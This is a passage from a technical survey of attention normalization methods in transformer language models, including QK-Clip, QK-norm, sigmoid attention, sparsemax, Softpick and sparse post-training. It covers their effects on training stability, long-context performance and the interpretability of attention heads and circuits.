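With c = 50, a score of 10 becomes 9.9, a score of 100 becomes 48, and a score of 1,000 becomes 50. The cap limits the scores that softmax receives, but the *Kimi K2* report objects that the scores before the cap can keep growing. Scores of 900 and 1,000 both become almost exactly 50, so the head gives the two tokens almost equal weight, and hardly any gradient passes through the cap to correct this.

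The Kimi team proposed QK-Clip instead, which acts on the weights. After each update, the training program looks up the largest score Sₘₐₓ that a head produced in the current batch and compares it with a threshold τ. If the score is too large, the program shrinks both of the head's matrices:

W_Q ← √γ · W_Q and W_K ← √γ · W_K, with γ = τ / Sₘₐₓ

For a largest score of 400 and a threshold of 100, γ is 0.25. Each matrix shrinks by half, and all the head's scores fall to a quarter. (The formula is slightly different for the compressed keys that Kimi K2 uses.)

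Kimi K2 was trained with a clipping threshold of 100 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of heads needed clipping at least once. After that, every head's largest score fell below 100 and clipping had no further effect. In a test on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters and a threshold of 30, clipping made almost no difference to the loss.

Clipping also has limits. *Musec* (2026) found that at a high learning rate, models trained with Muon and QK-Clip did better than those trained with Muon alone, but their loss still oscillated. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) adjusts the learning rates of the query and key matrices to limit how fast scores can change. Training was about 10 percent faster than with QK-norm, but the runs lasted only 5,000 steps.

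### What open-weight models use

QK-norm is widespread. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten releases from early 2026. Arcee AI's Trinity Large and the softmax layers of Qwen3-Coder-Next both combine QK-norm with output gates, and Qwen3.5 continues Qwen3-Coder-Next's hybrid design. Raschka also lists OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 among the models with QK-norm.

Models that compress their keys to save memory had a reason to avoid normalizing keys, because they never form the full keys when generating text. Kimi K2 used QK-Clip for this reason, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, builds on Kimi K2. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports using QK-Clip with Muon. But compression no longer rules out normalization, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) normalizes the queries and the compressed entries directly and does not use clipping. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also applies Muon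 to each head's query and key weights separately, which performed better than updating all heads together.

### Reading the query-key matrix

Leaving position encoding aside, a head without QK-norm computes

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the layer-normalized inputs at the two positions. The score is bilinear, meaning linear in each input separately. One fixed matrix per head therefore describes what attends to what, and a researcher can study it without running the model. Each input is also a sum of contributions from earlier components, so the score splits exactly into a sum over pairs of contributions. Anthropic uses this property to expand scores into pairs of features.

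In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace circuits by splitting each head's matrix M into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and looking for the earlier components that write along them. They then remove these contributions in turn until the head no longer attends to the token in question. On a task of identifying the right name in a sentence, their circuits in Gemma 2 2B averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. They also show that a single matrix can still describe each head when a model uses biases and rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. But the models they tested, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2, don't use QK-norm.

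Even without QK-norm, a head's query-key matrix does not fully explain the head. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) examined 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that, in every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix's symmetric part were negative. It proves that this even split follows from the standard construction for almost any query and key matrices. The presence of negative eigenvalues therefore cannot by itself explain what a particular head does, although an earlier study had suggested that they make one GPT-2 head suppress attention to similar tokens.

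With QK-norm, the score becomes

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M′ xⱼ / (√d · r(qᵢ) · r(kⱼ))

M′ is still a fixed matrix, because the gains can be folded into it, but the two scales in the denominator depend on the tokens. The query's scale is the same for every token the head can attend to from position i, so it affects how sharply the head attends but not how it ranks those tokens. The key's scale can differ between those tokens, so it can change their ranking.

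Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two tokens have keys (3, 4) and (2, 0). The dot products are 3 and 2, so without QK-norm the first token gets more weight. QK-norm divides these by the keys' lengths, 5 and 2, which gives 0.6 and 1, so the second token gets more. The 4 in the first key adds nothing to the dot product, but it lengthens the key enough to rank the first token below the second. Removing it would raise the first token's score from 0.6 to 1. A method based only on M′ would show this component as having no effect.

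For a given text, researchers can record the scales and hold them constant, as they often do with layer normalization. The score then splits into contributions again, but this no longer describes the head on all texts, and it mispredicts interventions that change the scales. The other remedies have different consequences:

| Remedy | Score, without position encoding and constants | Does one matrix per head describe it? |
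|---|---|---|
| None | xᵢᵀ M xⱼ | Yes |
| QK-Clip | xᵢᵀ M xⱼ | Yes |
| Cap with tanh | c · tanh(xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / c) | Yes, up to the cap, which preserves the order |
| QK-norm | xᵢᵀ M′ xⱼ / (r(qᵢ) r(kⱼ)) | Only together with two scales per pair of tokens |
| QK-MAP | φ(xᵢ)ᵀ M φ(xⱼ) | Not in terms of the original inputs |

QK-Clip changes the weights only during training, so the finished model has ordinary bilinear scores. QK-MAP, Tao and colleagues' alternative to QK-norm, replaces each input with sines and cosines of learned combinations of its channels. The resulting features have a fixed length but still depend on the input's size. At 7 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.86 with QK-MAP and 2.90 with QK-norm. But the sine of a sum does not split into a separate contribution from each term, so QK-MAP probably makes the scores harder to trace.

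### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study appears to have compared circuits, or the usefulness of query-key matrices, in matched models with and without QK-norm. In the closest experiment, Tao and colleagues measured the information in key lengths by swapping the lengths between texts in 190-million-parameter models while keeping the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention, which shows that ordinary heads use key length to signal which tokens matter. It rose by only 0.00012 with QK-norm, but a small increase was almost guaranteed because QK-norm makes the lengths nearly equal.

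A model with QK-norm has to express this information through direction instead. That could make heads easier to read, because researchers would have one less property to track, but it could crowd more features into the same directions. QK-norm can also make some tasks harder to learn. In a toy task from *QUEST* (2026) where the lengths of the input vectors give a first clue to the answer, models that normalized both queries and keys had a success rate of about zero, while models that left at least one unnormalized did reasonably well.

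*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) tracked how a circuit formed in models with QK-norm. The learned gains raised the limit on attention scores from 8.0 to between 20.5 and 36.9. The run that reached 36.9 never formed the circuit, while another formed it when the limit was still close to 8. The limit was therefore not what kept the circuit from forming, but the study did not train models without QK-norm for comparison.

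Tao and colleagues' larger models would suit such a comparison because those with 760 million parameters or more have nearly the same loss with and without QK-norm. A difference in circuit size or in the accuracy of predicted interventions would therefore be hard to attribute to one model simply being better.

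## Sigmoid attention: weighing each token independently

QK-norm and clipping limit the scores that go into softmax. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax itself and computes each weight from a single score:

wⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sⱼ + b)))

The bias b is the same for every token that a query can attend to. A head can attend fully to several tokens or to none, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

### A bias that depends on length

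At the start of training, scores are close to 0, so without a bias each token gets a weight of about 0.5. At the end of a 4,096-token text, the weights therefore add up to about 2,048, while softmax weights always add up to 1. Ramapuram and colleagues identify the resulting large outputs early in training as the main problem with earlier versions of sigmoid attention. In a one-layer language model, sigmoid attention did worse than softmax until they shifted the scores down.

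With their bias of b = −log n, the weight becomes

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + n)

With the bias, a token scoring 0 gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so n such tokens have a total weight just below 1. In the three-token example with scores of 2, 0 and −1, the bias lowers the weights to 0.71, 0.25 and 0.11, and their total from 1.65 to 1.07.

The biased rule is close to softmax when one token stands out. If every other token has a score of 0, softmax divides exp(sⱼ) by exp(sⱼ) + n − 1, almost the same denominator as in the biased rule. The rules differ when several tokens stand out. Suppose 3 of 1,000 tokens have a score of 10 and the rest have 0. Sigmoid attention gives each of the three a weight of 0.96, while softmax gives each 0.33.

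The bias does not prevent dilution. A token needs a score of log n to get a weight of one half, which is about the lead it would need under softmax.

An older fix leaves the scores unchanged and divides each sigmoid by n. This also keeps the total below 1, but it limits each token's weight to at most 1/n.

### What the theory covers

Ramapuram and colleagues prove that transformers with sigmoid attention are universal approximators. They can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain, provided that reordering the function's input reorders its output in the same way. Softmax transformers have the same property. Both proofs use layers that summarize the whole sequence, based on the difference between the largest and smallest entries for softmax and the sum of all entries above a threshold for sigmoid. These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but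 not that training will find them.

A second result limits how strongly a small change in the input can affect a layer's output. If no input vector is longer than R, the limit for sigmoid attention grows like R² times a factor that increases exponentially with the largest score and levels off only at about n. For softmax, some inputs have an effect at least proportional to R² exp(cR²), for some constant c. The exponential factor in the sigmoid limit narrows the difference between the two. In direct measurements at several sequence lengths, sigmoid attention with the length bias was less sensitive than softmax, and both were far below their theoretical limits.

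The derivatives also suggest that sigmoid attention should train more stably. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which never exceeds 0.25, and its derivative with respect to any other score is zero. If two tokens both have scores of 1,000, raising one score by 1 percent would give that token nearly all of a softmax head's attention, but both sigmoid weights would stay at practically 1. However, a sigmoid weight this close to 1 gets almost no gradient, so training can't easily correct it.

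### Does sigmoid attention need less data?

*Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats a single attention head as a mixture of experts, in which each token's value is an expert's output and its weight is the expert's gate. The data are noisy outputs of an unknown mixture, and the learner uses least squares to fit a model with more experts than the true mixture has. The paper compares how many data points the learner needs under sigmoid and softmax attention to estimate each expert to within an error of ε.

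For linear experts, the kind that an attention head's value matrix produces, sigmoid gates need on the order of 1/ε² data points, while softmax gates may need a number that grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. Sigmoid gates have this advantage only if at least one of the experts that the fitted model duplicates has a gate that depends on the input. Otherwise, some changes to a gate have the same effect on the output as changes to its expert, and telling the two apart takes a lot of data with either kind of gate.

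In simulations with linear experts, the error fell as n^(−0.46) with sigmoid gates and n^(−0.07) with softmax gates, where n is now the number of data points. At those rates, halving the error takes about 4.5 times as much data with sigmoid gates and about 20,000 times as much with softmax.

It is doubtful that this carries over to language models. The theory gives every expert its own parameters, but in real attention all tokens share the same query, key and value matrices. The favorable result for sigmoid also concerns the distance to the best approximation with surplus experts, which may differ from the true mixture. When Yan and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention did better on four of six benchmarks and worse on two, but both models averaged 56.2 percent.

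### Results in language, vision and speech

Ramapuram and colleagues compared the rules in language models that used the length bias and ALiBi, a position signal that lowers the scores of distant tokens. The table shows average benchmark scores in percent.

| Parameters | Text length | Extra normalization | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | No | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | No | 48.2 | 49.2 |
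| 1 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 50.2 | 49.4 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 59.6 | 59.0 |

At 4,096 tokens, slight instabilities hurt the sigmoid model's performance. An extra normalization layer on the attention output fixed this, and both 7-billion-parameter models include it. The remaining differences are small, so the results support the claim that the two rules perform equally well, but not that sigmoid attention performs better.

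Sigmoid attention also matched softmax in image classification and in three kinds of self-supervised image training. Most of the image models needed no bias, but removing LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned number, lowered classification accuracy by 1 percentage point.

In speech recognition, sigmoid models had word error rates within 0.3 percentage points of softmax models on the standard test sets, but their training was unstable without QK-norm. Making the bias depend on length helped on longer recordings. With rotary position encoding, the error rate on recordings of more than 30 seconds was 8.6 percent with the length-dependent bias, 21.8 percent with a learned bias that started at −10, and 9.5 percent with softmax.

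Sigmoid attention is faster because it can compute each weight as soon as it has that token's score, while softmax has to track the largest score and the sum of exponentials across the whole text. The 17 percent speed-up applies only to the attention computation. In a realistic complete system, inference was about 8 percent faster and training about 4 percent.

### Later tests and a conspicuous failure

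*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 Transformer modifications using the same training recipe, and sigmoid attention came last. At 1.2 billion parameters, its validation loss was only slightly worse than the baseline's (2.547 compared with 2.489), but its average score on 12 benchmarks was 32.2 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for the baseline. At 3 billion parameters, the averages were 31.9 and 49.9 percent. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42 percent to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's attention was too diffuse to select a single token.

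Their version starts with a bias of 0 and divides each sigmoid by the text length, so at the training length of 1,024 tokens no token can get a weight above 1/1,024. Ramapuram and colleagues recommend a different version. Their 7-billion-parameter sigmoid model scored 66.5 percent on LAMBADA, compared with 67.2 percent for its softmax counterpart, so sigmoid attention can support this kind of lookup.

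Too little focus may not be the whole explanation. An average of 32 percent is about what random guessing would score on these tests, which is surprising for a model with a nearly normal loss. The division by n could be responsible. If n is the length of the current input, a 100-token prompt makes attention outputs about ten times as large as they were at the same positions in training. This is a conjecture, but the other model with a nearly normal loss and a large drop in accuracy used Nakanishi's length-scaled softmax, which also depends on n.

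Other tests of sigmoid attention in language models gave mixed results. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that 152-million-parameter models learned more slowly with sigmoid attention and reached a worse validation loss, but the rule as written in that paper has no length bias. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) attributes the instability of sigmoid attention to losing the rescaling that normalization provides. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a benchmark average of 51.9 percent at 760 million parameters, compared with 48.7 percent for a standard transformer. Its model also limits attention to a window and combines two position signals, so it is unclear how much sigmoid attention contributed.

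The most favorable results for sigmoid attention come from biology. In *Better Models, Faster Training*, Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026) trained 160-million-parameter models on the gene activity of 131.6 million cells, with genes as tokens. Several genes can regulate another gene at the same time, so they expected attention to suit the data better if tokens didn't compete for weight. Sigmoid attention had a lower validation loss than softmax on all six held-out datasets.

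They also trained both models on sequences of 8,192 tokens without gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that limits the size of updates. The softmax model diverged after about 55,000 steps, and the largest score in its first layer rose from about 20 to 230 million. The sigmoid model trained normally for all 80,000 steps. This fits the argument from the derivatives, but softmax also trained well in the main experiments, which used clipping.

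### Deleting stored tokens

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text, and deleting some of them saves memory. *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (Li, 2026) tested whether the normalization rule affects how well a model can learn what to delete. Li trained models with 123 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens. Most layers learned a gate g between 0 and 1 for each token, and the next layer multiplied the token's value by g and added log g to its attention score. A penalty pushed the gates toward zero. After training, Li deleted the entries whose gates were below a threshold.

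He set the bias at each position to −log of the number of tokens visible there. With a fixed bias of −log 4,096, ten tokens with scores of 0 would have a total weight of only 0.002, so heads would initially output almost nothing at the beginning of a text.

The table compares the learned gates with H2O, an existing method that keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention. Li applied H2O to models without gates and deleted the same share of entries.

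| Position encoding | Rule | Perplexity without gates or deletion | Entries deleted | Perplexity with learned gates | Perplexity with H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Softmax | 22.08 | 19% | 22.51 | 22.15 |
| Rotary | Sigmoid | 22.44 | 20% | 22.42 | 22.48 |
| None | Softmax | 23.40 | 10% | 23.58 | 23.42 |
| None | Sigmoid | 24.60 | 32% | 24.64 | 25.11 |

Sigmoid attention had higher perplexity than softmax when nothing was deleted, but learned deletion barely raised it. With softmax, the learned gates did worse than H2O. Softmax with H2O still had the lowest perplexity at about 20 percent deletion, so sigmoid attention learned to delete better but did not produce the better model. Li trained only one model per configuration, so the smallest differences are unreliable.

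Independent weights may explain this. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and the second has a gate of 0.05. Under softmax, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, and deleting the second token raises the first one's weight to 1. Under sigmoid attention with a fixed bias, the first token's weight is the same whether the second is present, gated or deleted. Training with gates therefore prepares a model for actual deletion better under sigmoid attention than under softmax.

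Sigmoid attention did not tolerate random token deletion better than softmax attention. When Li removed a random 10 percent of tokens in the models without gates, attention outputs changed by about 57 percent of their size with both methods. When he removed half, the outputs changed by 113 percent with softmax and 367 percent with sigmoid attention.

### Reading weights that are not shares

Sigmoid attention still produces an explicit weight for each pair of tokens, and each weight reveals its score:

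sⱼ = log(wⱼ / (1 − wⱼ)) + log n

With three tokens (n = 3), a sigmoid weight of 0.25 means a score of 0, whatever the other two tokens are. A softmax weight shows only how a token's score compares with the others. In models without QK-norm, researchers can also split the score into contributions from earlier components, so they can trace a sigmoid weight back to those components without considering the other tokens.

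Independence also simplifies causal interventions. Hiding one token from a softmax head removes its contribution but also enlarges the others. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, hiding the first token raises the other weights from 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.73 and 0.27. With sigmoid attention, the other weights stay at 0.25 and 0.11 if the researcher keeps the bias fixed. Recalculating the bias for two tokens would change them to 0.33 and 0.16, but in a long text one token affects the bias negligibly.

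Unlike a softmax weight, a sigmoid weight doesn't show a token's share of the total weight. A softmax weight of 0.5 means that the token has as much weight as all the others together. With sigmoid attention, a token might have a weight of 0.5 while 999 others have 0.002 each. Those other tokens are nearly invisible in a plot, but together they have about four times its weight.

The total weight is also informative. If a head gives every matching token a weight near 1, three matches with the same value vector produce about three times the output of one, a difference that a softmax average would hide. In Li's gated sigmoid models, the standard deviation of the total across positions, averaged over layers, was 48 percent of the mean with rotary encoding and 44 percent without. Some of this variation may reflect position rather than content, but an attention map of such a model should show the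 total at each position next to the individual weights.

The extra normalization in Ramapuram and colleagues' largest models weakens these advantages. It rescales the attention output to a standard size, so doubling every attention weight in the layer would leave the result unchanged. Removing one token still doesn't affect the other tokens' weights, but it changes the scale of their contributions, so the tokens' effects on the residual stream are no longer independent.

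Most of these points follow from the formula. The main measurements from inside sigmoid language models are Li's totals and Gu and colleagues' finding that sinks are nearly absent. Nobody appears to have published a circuit analysis of such a model or trained sparse autoencoders on one, so it is unknown whether its circuits are smaller or its attention weights better predict the effects of interventions. Induction would be a good test case. If the current token has occurred three times before, a softmax induction head has to divide its weight among the three continuations, while a sigmoid head could attend fully to each.

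## Attention weights that reach zero, and whether sparsity makes models easier to read

Sigmoid weights are never exactly zero, but some other normalization rules set most weights to exactly zero. The resulting attention maps look much easier to read because a person has to consider only a few tokens. Researchers have recommended sparse attention for this reason since at least 2016, and later experiments provide evidence both for and against the recommendation.

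### Three rules that produce zeros

In a text of n tokens, the weights under ReLU attention are

wⱼ = max(sⱼ, 0) / n

*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) tested this rule in image models and found that dividing the ReLU weights by the sequence length n improved accuracy. The justification is mainly empirical, but the division does bring the weights to a scale similar to that of softmax weights, which average 1/n.

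Sparsemax comes from Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. To find the nearest weights that sum to one, it subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets whatever falls below zero to zero:

wⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0)

To find τ, one sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) exceeds the sum of the top k scores. The top k tokens get nonzero weights, and subtracting 1 from the sum of their scores, then dividing by k, gives τ. For example, with scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, k = 2 meets the condition because 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 exceeds the sum of 1.6, but k = 3 does not because 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5 is less than the sum of 1.1. So two tokens get nonzero weights, τ is (1.6 − 1) / 2 = 0.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

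Softpick, which Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, designed as a replacement for softmax, has different expressions above and below the line:

wⱼ = max(exp(sⱼ) − 1, 0) / Σₖ |exp(sₖ) − 1|

A token with a negative score gets a weight of zero but still adds to the denominator. The weights therefore sum to less than one whenever any score is negative.

| Rule | Weights for scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5 | Weights after lowering every score by 2 |
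|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53, 0.35, 0.12 | 0.53, 0.35, 0.12 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| ReLU, divided by n | 0.33, 0.20, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Softpick | 0.59, 0.28, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only ReLU attention and Softpick can abstain, because they compare each score with a fixed zero. (This is why ReLU attention can solve the task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* without a sink.)

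### What zeros do to training and to long texts

An attention weight that reaches exactly zero can be hard to raise again during training. Under sparsemax, if k tokens have nonzero weights, the derivative of each of those weights is 1 − 1/k with respect to its own token's score and −1/k with respect to the score of any other token among the k. All other derivatives are zero, so a relevant token with zero weight gets no gradient to raise its score. If one token has all the weight, k is 1 and every derivative is zero. ReLU attention has the same problem with negative scores.

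Gao and Spratling compared attention normalization rules in small GPT-2 models, including three rules based on ReLU. All the rules had a similar loss at 1,000 tokens, but most alternatives got worse faster than softmax on longer texts. Gao and Spratling conjecture that more scores fall below zero as texts get longer, which cuts off the gradient. This explanation seems incomplete, because they lengthened the texts only after training, when gradients no longer change the model.

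Zuhri and colleagues first tried a version of Softpick in which negative scores did not count in the denominator. It eventually fell behind softmax in training, and they suspected that some heads had stopped producing any output and could not recover. Counting negative scores restores part of the gradient. When a negative score rises toward zero, its term in the denominator shrinks and the other weights grow, so the score still affects the output. But if all of a head's scores at a position are negative, every weight is zero and stays zero when the scores change slightly, so the scores get no gradient.

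Zeros have a clear advantage on long texts. Under sparsemax, a token that leads all others by at least 1 gets all the weight, however many others there are. Under softmax, a lead of 1 among 1,000 tokens gives a weight of 0.003. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove a similar result for the whole entmax family, whose weights are

wⱼ = max((α − 1)sⱼ − τ, 0)^(1/(α−1))

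α-entmax is sparsemax at α = 2 and becomes softmax as α approaches 1. For any α above 1, adding tokens with low enough scores leaves the existing weights unchanged, while under softmax every added token lowers them.

A fixed rule can also become too sparse. If scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and the lowest grows roughly like the square root of log n, where n is the number of tokens. In a long text, a head that should attend to many tokens therefore gives nonzero weight to too few. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head multiply its scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, where γ can be negative. With this scaling, a model trained on sequences of 64 tokens reached 95.3 percent accuracy on a synthetic retrieval task with 65,000 tokens. A modified treatment of position contributed to this result and also helped the competing rules.

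### Softpick at two sizes

Zuhri and colleagues trained Llama-style models of two sizes from scratch, some with softmax and others with Softpick. They used 52 billion tokens for the smaller size and 104 billion for the larger. In the table, a head has a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. Kurtosis measures how far the most extreme activations stand out from the rest.

| | Softmax, 340M parameters | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
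|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Kurtosis of activations | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
| Weights that are exactly zero | 4.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 95.6% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| SciQ accuracy | 74.9% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 80.4% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

The few zeros under softmax come from rounding. Softpick removed the sinks and almost all of the massive activations at both model sizes, which made the models easier to compress. When Zuhri and colleagues stored the models' weights at 2 to 8 bits, the small Softpick model consistently did better than the small softmax model.

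At 340 million parameters, the compression came with a final training loss only 0.004 higher. At 1.8 billion, the gap was 0.12, and Softpick did worse on every benchmark. Zuhri and colleagues tested only two sizes and used the same training settings for both rules, so better settings might narrow the gap. They offer two explanations.

One is that negative scores on irrelevant tokens reduce the weight of relevant ones. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have scores of −2. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.52, but Softpick gives it only 0.15 because each irrelevant token adds 0.86 to the denominator. If the head learns to separate them better by lowering the irrelevant scores to −5, the softmax weight rises to 0.96, but the Softpick weight falls to 0.13. Consistent with this, Softpick did not improve retrieval from long texts. At about 4,200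 tokens, it found a hidden passkey 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for softmax.

The other explanation is dead heads, which Zuhri and colleagues define as heads whose output is practically zero on at least 95 percent of tokens. In the large model, the share of dead heads fell from 43 percent after 10,000 steps to 21 percent at the end of training. In the small model, it fell from 17 to 9 percent. The steady decline suggests longer training might revive more heads.

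Removing the dead heads from the large model raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 20.9 to 21.5, so a fifth of its heads were nearly useless. In the small model, removing them raised perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4. Heads that write nothing on at least 19 out of 20 tokens can apparently be essential on the few remaining tokens, so a mostly blank attention map doesn't prove that a head is unimportant.

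In a comparison of shorter runs, more zeros did not mean fewer sinks. After 10,000 steps, 61 percent of attention weights were exactly zero in the version of Softpick that left negative scores out of the denominator, but 26 percent of its heads had sinks. Softmax with output gates had under 1 percent zeros and sinks in 2 percent of heads. The weights in this version of Softpick still sum to one unless every score is negative, so a head usually has to put its weight on some token.

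### Do the weights explain a prediction?

Zuhri and colleagues call Softpick's attention maps more legible, and the weights are easier to see. That doesn't settle whether the weights also explain what a model does, which researchers first debated for softmax.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradients, which measure how strongly a prediction responds to each word. They also found that they could replace the weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

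Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the network that computes them. They instead trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

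They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accept that, because alternative weights exist, no one should treat attention as the one faithful explanation. They think weights can plausibly explain a decision without being faithful to how the model reached it.

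Sparse attention doesn't necessarily show which words a classifier depends on, even when only three weights are nonzero. As *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) points out, the weights apply to vectors inside the model, and each vector may already contain information from many words.

They trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and transformers to classify movie reviews, single sentences and newsgroup posts. They then measured how evenly the input words influenced each internal vector, from 0 (only one word had influence) to 1 (all words had equal influence). For LSTMs on movie reviews, the value was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For transformers, it was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Because many words influence each vector, a zero weight on the vector at a word's position does not mean that the model ignored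 that word.

Meister and colleagues found that attention weights agreed much better with the importance of the model's internal vectors than with the importance of the words. Influence on the final prediction stayed widely spread across the words under every normalization rule they tried, so sparse attention did not single out a few influential words. They conclude that there is no good reason to believe that sparse attention makes models more interpretable.

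Two of their other results are less convincing. They varied sparsity with a parameter λ and report that the influence of the input words became more spread out as attention became sparser. But they define λ so that a larger value means sparser attention, and the correlations they give between λ and this spread are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. That would mean the influence became less spread out, the opposite of what they conclude.

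Meister and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between weights and word importance fell as sparsity rose. Part of this decline may come from the measure, Kendall's τ-b. Zero weights are tied, and ties in only one ranking lower the maximum possible correlation. For a review of 179 words, the average length in this dataset, a model with ten nonzero weights could reach at most 0.33, even if those weights ranked the ten most important words perfectly. With one nonzero weight, the maximum is 0.11. The finding that internal vectors mix many words does not depend on this measure, and it is the stronger argument. They also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made their own kind of explanation more useful.

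### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took a different approach. Instead of relying on a rule to produce zeros, they started from trained language models and penalized every nonzero weight. A penalty on ordinary softmax weights would only make them small, and small weights can still carry information. They therefore added a gate that is either 0 or 1 for each pair of tokens:

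aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × softmax(sᵢ)ⱼ

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and softmax(sᵢ)ⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight of token j. The gate uses the same query and key as the score but doesn't divide their dot product by the square root of their dimension. In GPT-2, whose heads have dimension 64, a score of 1 corresponds to a dot product of 8, which opens the gate with probability 0.9997, while a score of −1 opens it with probability 0.0003. The gate therefore works almost like a cutoff at zero, as in ReLU attention and Softpick.

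Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's loss:

minimize Σ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) subject to loss ≤ τ

where the sum runs over all layers, heads and pairs of tokens. In practice, the training program minimizes the number of open gates plus λ(loss − τ) and adjusts λ as it goes. While the loss is below the limit, λ falls, and the pressure to close gates dominates. If the loss rises above the limit, λ grows until the model recovers. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

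They applied this to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on texts of 64 tokens, and to OLMo-7B, on texts of 512 tokens. Only 0.22 percent of attention links stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent in OLMo. A head has 2,080 possible links in a 64-token text, counting each token's link to itself, so the average GPT-2 head kept about five. The loss limits were 3.50 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with losses of 3.48 and 2.25 for the original models. Both sparse models ended within 0.01 of their limits, and OLMo kept most of its original benchmark performance.

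### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then used pairs of prompts to search for circuits. In one task, the model reads "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and should predict "John". A second prompt has the same structure but a different answer. They replaced each head's activation with the one from the second prompt and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit consists of the highest-ranked heads that together preserve 90 percent of that preference while everything else stays frozen.

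GPT-2's tasks included choosing a year later than a given one, and OLMo's included completing the documentation of a Python function. Across tasks and models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. The difference in heads was larger on a separate prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a string of letters, where the original model needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse model needed 9. These nine heads showed cleaner induction patterns, each attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance.

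They also traced connections between features in GPT-2, replacing the MLPs with a trained substitute that outputs a sum of interpretable features. In the sparse model, explaining 90 percent of an average connection took 16 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Since closed links contribute exactly nothing, the analysis could skip them, which cut its running time from several hours to several minutes.

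### Why the two studies disagree

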